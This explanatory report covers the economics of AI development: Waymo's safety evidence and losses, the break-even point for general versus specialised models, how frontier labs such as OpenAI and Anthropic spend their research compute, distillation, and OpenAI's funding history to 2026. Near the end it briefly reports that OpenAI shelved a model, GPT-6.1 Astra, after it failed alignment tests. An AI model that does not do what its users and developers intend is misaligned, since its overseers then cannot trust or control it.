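Waymo began as a Google self-driving project in 2009. By autumn 2026 it was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*. Driving is one task, but the program has to handle almost anything that might happen on a street, and a mistake can kill someone.

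Waymo's latest set of sensors and computers costs under $20,000 per vehicle, less than half the price of the previous one, according to New Mobility News' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (2026). Waymo is replacing its converted Jaguars with the Ojai, a van that The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build* describes as the company's first vehicle designed for driverless taxi service. Sacra, an investment-research firm, put the fleet at about 4,000 vehicles in November 2026. Even if each vehicle cost $100,000 including equipment, the fleet would have cost $400 million, much less than Waymo raised that year.

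Proving that the cars are safe takes an enormous amount of driving. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to go without a fatal crash to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers:

miles = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − deaths per mile)

American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 95% confidence, the formula gives 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years of non-stop driving for 100 cars at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

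Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, close to the first of these distances, 275 million miles. That distance would be enough only if there were no deaths and the system stayed the same throughout. Waymo keeps changing its software and hardware, so miles driven by an older version are weaker evidence about the current one.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they provide useful evidence sooner. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. The comparison excludes motorways and adjusts for the parts of each city where the cars drive most. It also adjusts the human rate for injuries that nobody reports to the police, using a national estimate that may not fit every city.

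The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, found a smaller but still large difference. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police, based on about 50 million driverless miles. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's cars often travel empty, which reduces injuries because fewer people are in the cars.

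Every new city adds costs. Dünya's *Sürücüsüz taksilere 5 milyar dolarlık kredi* (2026) lists fitting out the vehicles, building centres to maintain and clean them, further work on the software, and meeting local rules. Unlike AlphaFold, which only has to be copied for a second customer, Waymo needs another fleet and people to look after it in a second city.

Alphabet reports Waymo's results only as part of Other Bets, its group of businesses outside Google. Other Bets had an operating loss of $7.5 billion on revenue of $1.5 billion in 2025, compared with a loss of $4.4 billion in 2024, according to Alphabet's *Management’s Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. The 2025 loss includes a $2.1 billion charge for Waymo employees' pay, based on Waymo's estimated stock value. Without that charge, the loss would have been $5.4 billion. Alphabet-level activities,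 the line that includes general AI research, lost $16.8 billion in 2025.

Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) reports that Other Bets lost $2.05 billion from July to September 2026, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier. At 500,000 rides a week, Waymo would have provided 6.5 million rides that quarter, so if the whole loss were Waymo's, it would be about $315 a ride. The true figure is lower because other businesses also lost money, and part of the loss pays for cities where Waymo has yet to open. Sacra estimated Waymo's annualized revenue in February at $355 million, or about $17 a ride at the 400,000 rides a week it was then providing.

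Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) names many outside investors, but Alphabet said in its filing that it provided the "significant majority" of the money. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) reported that Alphabet contributed $13 billion, which would leave $3 billion from everyone else. In October Waymo took on its first debt, a $5 billion loan, as Jayaprakash reported in *Alphabet's Waymo secures $5 billion term loan to accelerate expansion*. Lenders expect repayment whether or not Waymo becomes very profitable, so the loan suggests more confidence in the business than Alphabet's support alone would.

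### When a general model becomes cheaper

Building special-purpose systems means paying a separate cost for each use, and a company can decide on each use as it comes up. A general model needs one very large payment at the start, before anyone knows all the things it will be good for. The number of uses at which the general model becomes cheaper is

uses = G ÷ (S − A − V × (g − s))

G is the cost of developing the general model, S is the cost of developing one separate model, and A is the cost of adapting the general model to one use. V is the number of requests each use receives, and g and s are the costs of answering one request with the general model and with a separate model. The denominator is the amount saved on each use by not building a separate model.

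Suppose a general model costs $600 million to develop and lasts three years. Adapting it to a task costs $100,000, while building a separate model for that task costs $2 million. Each task receives 50 million requests over the three years. Each request costs 1 cent with the general model and 0.2 cents with a separate one, so the general model costs $400,000 more to run per task. It still saves $1.5 million per task before its development cost is counted, so it is cheaper overall if it is used for more than 400 tasks.

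The table changes one assumption at a time. In the two rows about quality, each mistake costs $1.

| Change to the example | Saving per use | Uses needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5 million | 400 |
| General model's cost falls to 0.4 cents a request | $1.8 million | 333 |
| Each use receives 200 million requests | $0.3 million | 2,000 |
| Each use receives 250 million requests | −$0.1 million | never cheaper |
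| General model makes one more mistake per 100 requests | $1.0 million | 600 |
| General model makes one fewer mistake per 100 requests | $2.0 million | 300 |
| A separate model costs only $300,000 | −$0.2 million | never cheaper |
| General model needs replacing every year | $1.5 million | 1,200 |

Running cost matters most for uses with heavy traffic, and above about 238 million requests per use, the separate model is cheaper however many uses there are. Quality matters most when mistakes are expensive. If each mistake cost $100 instead of $1, one more mistake in every 100 requests would cost $50 million per use, and no saving on development could make up for it.

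The number of uses is also a guess. If the general model in the example has only 200 uses, its developer has spent $300 million more than separate models would have cost. If it has 2,000, the developer has spent $2.4 billion less. A gamble between those two outcomes is worth taking if the chance of reaching 2,000 uses is above one in nine. An investor who expects people to keep finding new uses for general models for years can therefore rationally accept a high chance of losing money, even on a project that seems absurd to someone who counts only today's uses.

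If a company with one use can rent the general model at the costs above, it pays $600,000 over three years, compared with $2.1 million to build and run its own. The developer has to find the other 399 uses, but it will try to recover its $600 million by charging more than a request costs to answer.

This calculation fits BloombergGPT much better than it fits AlphaFold or Waymo. GPT-4 could already do most of the same work as BloombergGPT, so Bloomberg had to justify the cost of its own model against that alternative. In 2020, no general model could predict protein structures nearly as accurately as AlphaFold, so there was nothing to adapt. Most of Waymo's costs are for safety evidence, vehicles and operations, which it would have to pay for whichever model did the driving.

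### The case for small specialised models

By 2025 a company that wanted its own model could download a small open-weight model and train it further on a few thousand examples, instead of starting from scratch as Bloomberg had. This lowers the cost of a separate model. In the example above, a fall in that cost from $2 million to $300,000 was enough to make the general model uneconomic at any number of uses.

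Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at Nvidia made the broadest version of this case in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). AI agents, programs that carry out a job in many steps, make many calls to a language model for narrow, repetitive tasks such as filling in a form or choosing which tool to use. The researchers said that running a model with 7 billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 billion to 175 billion. They estimated that small models could take over 40% to 70% of the calls in three open-source agents. They judged this from each agent's design and did not test it by replacing the calls.

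A hospital or law firm can also run a small model on its own machines, without sending confidential records to a supplier, and no supplier can then withdraw the model or change its behaviour. Li and colleagues' results also show that in 2023 a model trained on one task could beat GPT-4 by a wide margin, at least at sorting headlines and finding names.

The best recent evidence comes from fields whose data is unlike ordinary text. Buntz reports that several open protein models, among them Boltz-2 from MIT and the drug company Recursion, roughly match AlphaFold 3 on standard tests of predicting how drugs attach to proteins. Their developers, with a fraction of Alphabet's money, caught up only two years after Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3. They have not caught up with IsoDDE, which is harder to match because it is secret.

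General models improve quickly, so a small model that outperforms them today may not do so for long. GPT-4 is very weak by the standards of late 2026, and the 2023 results for headlines might be different with GPT-6. A company that rents a general model gets each improvement for little more than the cost of retesting its product, while a company with 50 small models has to test, update and sometimes retrain all of them.

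A dedicated model can also be expensive to run if few people use it. One GPU rented at $2 an hour costs $17,520 a year. If it answers 100,000 requests a year, each costs about 17.5 cents, far more than the 1 cent assumed for the general model. A developer with millions of customers can keep its chips busy almost all the time. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge this objection and expect better software for sharing machines to reduce the problem.

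Many products will probably use both small specialised models and large general ones. The small model can handle routine requests and pass difficult ones to the general model, whose answers can later help train the small one if the supplier's terms allow it. The small model lowers running costs, but it still depends on someone having paid to develop the large one. Isomorphic Labs already combines its specialised models of molecules with AI agents that reason about biology.

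## Where a frontier lab's compute goes, and what it costs to catch up, 2023 to 2026

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, probably cost about $400 million to train. In 2024, when most of that training took place, OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute. It spent most of the rest on work that customers never saw.

### From small experiments to a released model

Researchers planning a general model first test ideas on small ones, such as a change to the network's design or the mix of training text. They can then use a scaling law to judge whether an improvement would last in a model thousands of times larger. Small tests can mislead because some ideas help a small model but not a large one. Others, including the Transformer, save more as training compute grows, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), so a small test can undervalue them. Labs therefore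 repeat the promising tests at larger sizes, which is far more expensive.

Using existing models to generate training data also takes compute. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating it, so if the two models are the same size, generating the data adds about a third to the computation used for training. But labs throw much of the output away. A lab that keeps only the one solution in four that passes a check does more computation generating the data than training on it.

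In the final run, the model first learns to predict text and then goes through later training, including reasoning training, which has been very important since 2024. Estimates of a final run's cost usually include both stages. Either stage can fail, and a run can last for months. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes Anthropic's share prospectus, which warns that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed". A lab may also finish a model and never sell it because it is disappointing or too expensive to run.

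Suppose a final training run costs $100 million. Before it, the lab runs 500 small experiments, each with 0.2% of the final run's compute, and 20 larger ones with 10% each. These experiments cost $300 million in total. The lab also spends $100 million on generating data and $100 million on a full-size model that it abandons. The final run is therefore a sixth of the $600 million total.

### How Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending

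The $5 billion estimate for 2024 comes from Epoch AI, which worked from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which would mean OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024. It added this to the $3 billion for training because nobody outside the company knows how OpenAI separates the two. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion.

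Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. GPT-4.5 was much the most expensive. Satellite images and other evidence suggested that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, and Epoch AI assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With a middle value from each range, the cost is

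63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

The lowest values give a cost of $130 million and the highest give $1.2 billion. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model for most of 2024, was far cheaper to train. Epoch AI estimated that its training took 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $16 million to $80 million at 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

The estimate that a tenth of research compute went to final runs therefore depends mostly on the cost of GPT-4.5. If that was $1.2 billion, the share would be about a quarter. The documents also relied on forecasts for the last three months of the year. But no plausible change to these assumptions would bring the share close to half.

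Final training runs would make up a larger share of operations than of spending, because chips stand idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix faults or wait for the next job. If final runs reached 35% utilisation and everything else 20%, a tenth of the money spent on final runs would buy about 16% of the total computation.

### The same calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai

OpenAI has to find out what works before anyone else does, so it might need to run unusually many experiments. To check this, Denain and Wu looked at MiniMax and Z.ai, the two Chinese developers that published their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They matched each company's research compute to the models it released about three months later. The last row of the table is the product of the other two.

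| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

A company that follows others should be able to skip some experiments and spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is hardly higher than OpenAI's.

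MiniMax's figure is also uncertain. It depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose final run may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a likely range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is probably too low, because MiniMax's total still includes the Hailuo experiments, which Denain and Wu could not remove. The comparison shows that small developers, too, spend most of their research compute on something other than the models they release, but with three companies and such wide ranges, it cannot show how much followers save on research.

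### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic has published the fullest accounts of any frontier lab, in the prospectus it filed in October before a planned share sale (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026) and a later amendment. The prospectus covered the first half of 2026, and the amendment, filed in November, added the third quarter. The 2026 figures are unaudited, but a company is legally responsible for what it tells investors in a prospectus, so they are better evidence than leaked slides.

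Anthropic does not disclose how it divides compute between research and customers, so Tom's Hardware estimated the split from the filed totals. All figures are for the first half of 2026.

| | Billions of dollars | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.29 | filed |
| All compute and infrastructure | 8.95 | filed |
| Cost of revenue, mainly running Claude for paying customers | 2.38 | filed |
| Free use of Claude | at most 0.64 | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
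| Training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude | at least 5.93 | Tom's Hardware's estimate |

Tom's Hardware counted the whole cost of revenue as compute, so serving paying customers accounted for at most 27%. At least 66% went on research and internal use. Internal use includes ordinary office work by Anthropic's staff as well as experiments. The company has not said how much final training runs cost.

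Anthropic spent 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers, down from 88 cents a year earlier. Revenue had grown 14-fold, while the cost of serving had little more than doubled. The share fell partly because Anthropic was short of chips and could not serve everyone who wanted to buy. It also depends on how Anthropic divides the cost of shared machines between research and serving. If $2 billion of the computing it booked as research had really been for customers, serving would have taken 27 cents of each dollar, which would still leave a wide margin.

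The next table gives the quarterly results in billions of dollars. Revenue and operating results for the second and third quarters come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Compute costs come from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) for the second quarter and *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) for the third. The first quarter's figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter's.

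| 2026 | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter. It had ordered most of its machines 12 to 18 months earlier, before it knew how fast demand would grow, and when sales jumped, revenue grew more than twice as fast as the compute bill. In the third quarter it needed more compute than it had ordered, so it used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, about half of the quarter's total, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. Its operating loss that quarter also included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity, without which it would have made an operating profit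 of about $1.4 billion.

The losses reported in headlines were much larger. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) explains that about $94.3 billion of this was an accounting charge unrelated to the cost of building Claude. The charge records the rise in value of notes that investors can exchange for Anthropic shares.

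Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts that spending at $433 million for all of 2023, less than Anthropic now spends in a week. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year. By 10 November 2026, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of future purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with some running to 2045.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

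In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, published V3, a general model that cost $5.576 million to train. When DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, a few weeks later, investors began to doubt that American labs needed to spend billions, and technology shares fell sharply.

The figure is easy to check. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 says the training took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, which it priced at $2 an hour. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, that takes

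6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

To do that much arithmetic in 2.788 million hours, the chips would have needed to average about 33% of the H800's peak speed in the standard number format. That is near the top of Denain and Wu's range but quite possible, especially as DeepSeek did much of the computation in a faster, less precise format.

DeepSeek's report also says the sum excludes earlier research and experiments on the design, training methods and data. The sum also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying a cluster, since it prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them. If V3's final run took the same share of research compute as those of the three companies above, the research compute behind it would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. That is still far less than OpenAI's $5 billion, though OpenAI's figure covers a year's work on many models.

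V3 was also closer to the trend than the reaction implied. GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million, according to Cottier and colleagues, and V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. If the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factor of three each year, a model as good as GPT-4 would have cost about $5.9 million by then. V3 was somewhat better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek beat the trend, but most of the saving came from starting later.

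### Copying ideas

A follower saves money as soon as it knows that something is possible. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, several labs produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, against perhaps 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, though the o1 figure is close to a guess. In special-purpose AI, a small academic team also nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 within seven months.

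Ideas spread through papers, gossip and people changing jobs, and labs that are catching up can also pay their researchers less. Epoch AI puts a junior researcher's pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

A follower can gain only so much this way. Even one that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep working in the meantime. Leaders copy too, and open-weight developers publish a good deal for them to use. OpenAI can apply DeepSeek's more efficient training methods with far more chips than DeepSeek has. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together, and Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for a gap of that size.

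### Distillation

A follower can save more by learning from a rival's model directly. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to predict them. The strict form also uses the probabilities the stronger model assigned to words it did not output. A company buying answers from a closed model usually sees only the text, but the text can contain worked solutions that would have taken experts a long time to write.

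DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI collected the scores, which are percentages. AIME is a school mathematics competition, MATH has easier competition problems, and GPQA is a set of doctoral-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
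| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Distilling R1 can take as few as 4 billion tokens. Training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them requires about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which costs roughly $1,200 at 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. That covers only the final training step, since Alibaba had already trained Qwen and DeepSeek had already trained R1.

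The smaller models kept most of R1's skill on the easier problems but lost far more on AIME and GPQA, so the compute saved by distillation depends a good deal on the test. On MATH, distillation was equivalent to multiplying the original training compute by a hundred or more, while on GPQA it was equivalent to only a several-fold increase. Epoch AI thinks distillation can probably reduce the compute needed for a model with broad abilities several-fold, but not tenfold. It calls this a weak guess and says the evidence is patchy.

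Some labs have distilled rivals' models without permission. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and said that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges. Epoch AI thinks the exchanges could have contained 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as it takes to distil R1. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, they would have cost $1.5 million, about 1% of MiniMax's spending on research compute.

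Even so, distillation doesn't remove the need for research. Distilled models tend to do better on the tests their developers targeted than on other work, and a lab that wants broad reasoning ability probably still has to run its own reinforcement learning. A frontier lab can also restrict access to its best model. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has vetted, which makes it much harder to collect millions of the model's answers.

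### Falling prices and the lag of open-weight models

Customers benefit from all this through lower prices. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, halving roughly every three months. The cost of some results has fallen much faster. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a doctoral-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate.

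These are costs of using a model. They fall faster than the cost of training one because developers both get the same ability from smaller models, which need less computation per answer, and run those models on better chips with better software. The 13-fold figure shows how quickly the owner of the best model loses the power to charge a high price for the same work, but not what it would cost to build a rival to last year's best model.

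Another measure of how long a lead lasts is the time open-weight models take to match closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI put this average lag at about three months on its index of benchmark scores. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, had been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. In April, its *Keeping up with the GPTs* described the open-weight lag as roughly constant, although the difference in training compute had grown.

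The difference in ability can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. If models improve twice as fast, a six-month lag covers twice as much improvement. Tang Jie, who founded Z.ai, said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

Open-weight models are probably further behind than the published figures suggest, because training with the benchmarks in mind inflates a developer's scores. The lag also depends on which companies release their models' weights. Meta was once the best-known advocate of open-weight models but has been moving towards closed ones, and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same. If the best open developers stop releasing weights, the lag will grow even if their research doesn't slow down.

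### What a short lead earns

One view is that frontier labs are spending billions on an advantage that others can soon buy for very little. OpenAI's experience in 2024 supports this. It was at or near the front all year, but it spent about $6.8 billion on research compute and inference, against revenue of about $3.7 billion. Prices have kept falling since. Anthropic reported that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

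The other view is that customers pay so much for the best model that a lab can recover its research costs in a few months. The best evidence is Anthropic's accounts for 2026. After the costs of serving customers, marketing, and fees to companies that resell Claude, Anthropic kept about $10.7 billion of its revenue in the first half of the year, or $1.8 billion a month. Tom's Hardware estimates that its research compute for the same half-year cost $5.93 billion, which a little over three months of that income would have covered.

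Salaries, shares for employees and other costs used up the rest and left Anthropic with an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year. But paying employees in shares takes no cash, and Tully calculates that the company had free cash flow of about $3.45 billion after capital expenditure. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion. It had therefore used less than $10 billion, although fundraising on that scale usually suggests that a company is burning cash.

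The price cuts also look less damaging in this light. The $600 million was under 4% of third-quarter revenue. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, cut customers' cost per task by about 40% without reducing the company's margins, because the model was also more efficient to run. A leading lab benefits from falling costs too, as long as it improves its models at least as fast as its rivals.

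The weakness of this argument is that each round of research costs more than the last. If Anthropic's research compute quadrupled in line with its total compute bill, six months of it would cost about $24 billion. At the rate it earned in the first half, Anthropic would need more than 13 months to pay for that. Income from one lead covers the cost of the next only while sales grow about as fast as the research budget.

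Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. In the year to September 2027, the company must pay $70.7 billion under its purchase commitments and leases, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* calculates that annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover the full commitments. Tully found that about 70% of the main contracts, by value, were non-cancellable. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said a company in this position could go bankrupt if it planned for revenue to grow tenfold a year and revenue grew fivefold.

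Anthropic's results are good evidence that a short lead can be very profitable, but they come from one unusually successful company over nine months. They don't show that such a lead would earn as much for three or four labs at once, or that customers will value the next improvement as highly as the last.

In accounting terms, frontier research now resembles maintenance more than investment. A lab that stopped doing it would look very profitable for a few months, because most of its compute bill would be gone while its customers kept paying. Within a year, those customers could probably get the same work elsewhere for a small fraction of the price.

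## OpenAI after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI had few customers before 30 November 2022, when it released ChatGPT, a free website where anyone could ask one of its language models questions. The model, GPT-3.5, was a successor to GPT-3, which software developers had been paying to use since 2020. Much of what the public noticed about GPT-3.5 came from a further stage of training, in which OpenAI paid people to write good answers to sample requests and to rank the model's answers. OpenAI then trained a scoring model to predict the rankings, and used reinforcement learning to make the language model favour answers that scored highly.

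Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had tested this method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with human grading, to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large, with 175 billion.

ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, and in February 2023 OpenAI began to sell a better version for $20 a month. Three years later it had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). More than 900 million people were using ChatGPT every week, so only about one in 18 had a consumer subscription.

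Free users cost OpenAI far more than they cost an ordinary website, because every answer takes time on a chip. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent over $8 billion on inference in 2025, around half of it on free users. About $250 million went on short videos made with Sora 2, an app with 9 million downloads. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that OpenAI shut Sora down in 2026.

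Altman had once described advertising as a last resort, but ChatGPT began showing adverts in February 2026. By August they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). In November Brockman said that business customers now provided most of OpenAI's revenue.

### Investors and their conditions

Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT came out. Press reports put it at $10 billion, and OpenAI paid much of that money back to Microsoft to rent its data centres. Microsoft also received about 20% of OpenAI's revenue, according to reports that Epoch AI cites, though neither company has confirmed the percentage.

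In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had the legal right to remove him but could not have kept the company together without him.

Later investors wanted ordinary shares in a conventional company, and made their funding conditional on a restructuring. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion round in March 2025, could withhold $10 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring that October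 removed the caps on investors' profits and left the nonprofit in control. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, which gave up its right of first refusal as OpenAI's computing supplier.

| Date | New money | Valuation, including the new money | Largest investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | about $10 billion | not disclosed | Microsoft |
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Thrive Capital |
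| March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | SoftBank |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | Amazon |

By January 2025 OpenAI needed more computing capacity than Microsoft could supply. That month it announced Stargate, a plan to build $500 billion of American data centres over four years with the software company Oracle, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. Its partners would raise most of the money, and OpenAI would use the machines. According to The Decoder, the deals OpenAI announced during 2025 with Oracle and the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom covered more than 30 gigawatts of capacity in all. Epoch AI puts the cost of a typical AI data centre at $38 billion a gigawatt, so that much capacity would cost about $1.1 trillion to build.

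Estimates of how much OpenAI has promised to pay vary widely. PitchBook (2026) puts its infrastructure obligations at $1.15 trillion. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) cites a July report of more than $665 billion in chip and data-centre commitments. The higher figure probably includes announcements that are not yet binding.

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Smaller investors brought the round to $122 billion by the end of March. Amazon announced it would start with $15 billion and add the other $35 billion "when certain conditions are met". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) gives the conditions as a stock-market listing or a technological milestone.

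The contract was less strict than that suggests. GeekWire found in the filings that Amazon could buy its remaining shares whenever it liked. It could be forced to buy them if it or OpenAI met a milestone, whose definition Amazon blacked out, or if OpenAI moved towards a listing. Amazon had paid the full amount by the end of July without explaining why, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had not listed by then, but it had filed confidentially to do so in June. GeekWire's description of the contract suggests that a filing followed by a notice to Amazon may have been enough to force the purchase.

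### From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-4, released in March 2023, could interpret images and scored 86.4% on MMLU, the exam questions on which Chinchilla had scored 67.6% a year earlier. The next large advance was the reasoning model o1, in September 2024. On AIME, the school mathematics competition, OpenAI reported 74% for o1 and 12% for GPT-4o, the main model it was selling at the time. GPT-5, released in August 2025, combined quick answers and long reasoning in one product. GPT-5.6 Sol followed in June 2026, and Brockman credits it with restarting the company's growth after a slow first half of the year.

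OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It never released the model between them, GPT-6.1 Astra, so it earned nothing from customers for the money it spent developing that model. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its users and developers intend.

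Mathematics gives the clearest evidence of what the research achieved, because a proof is either right or wrong. FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Each has a definite answer, such as a large number, that a program can check and a model is unlikely to guess. When Epoch AI introduced the hardest set, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that had defeated every AI, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

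Benchmark scores depend on how the test is run. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25% on the original FrontierMath, but Epoch AI measured about 10% for the version that went on sale the following April, which used less computation. OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark and had access to many of its problems. Problems that nobody has solved avoid both difficulties, because no answer could have been available to a model beforehand.

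On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, says the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Mathematicians had to check the other papers by reading them. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

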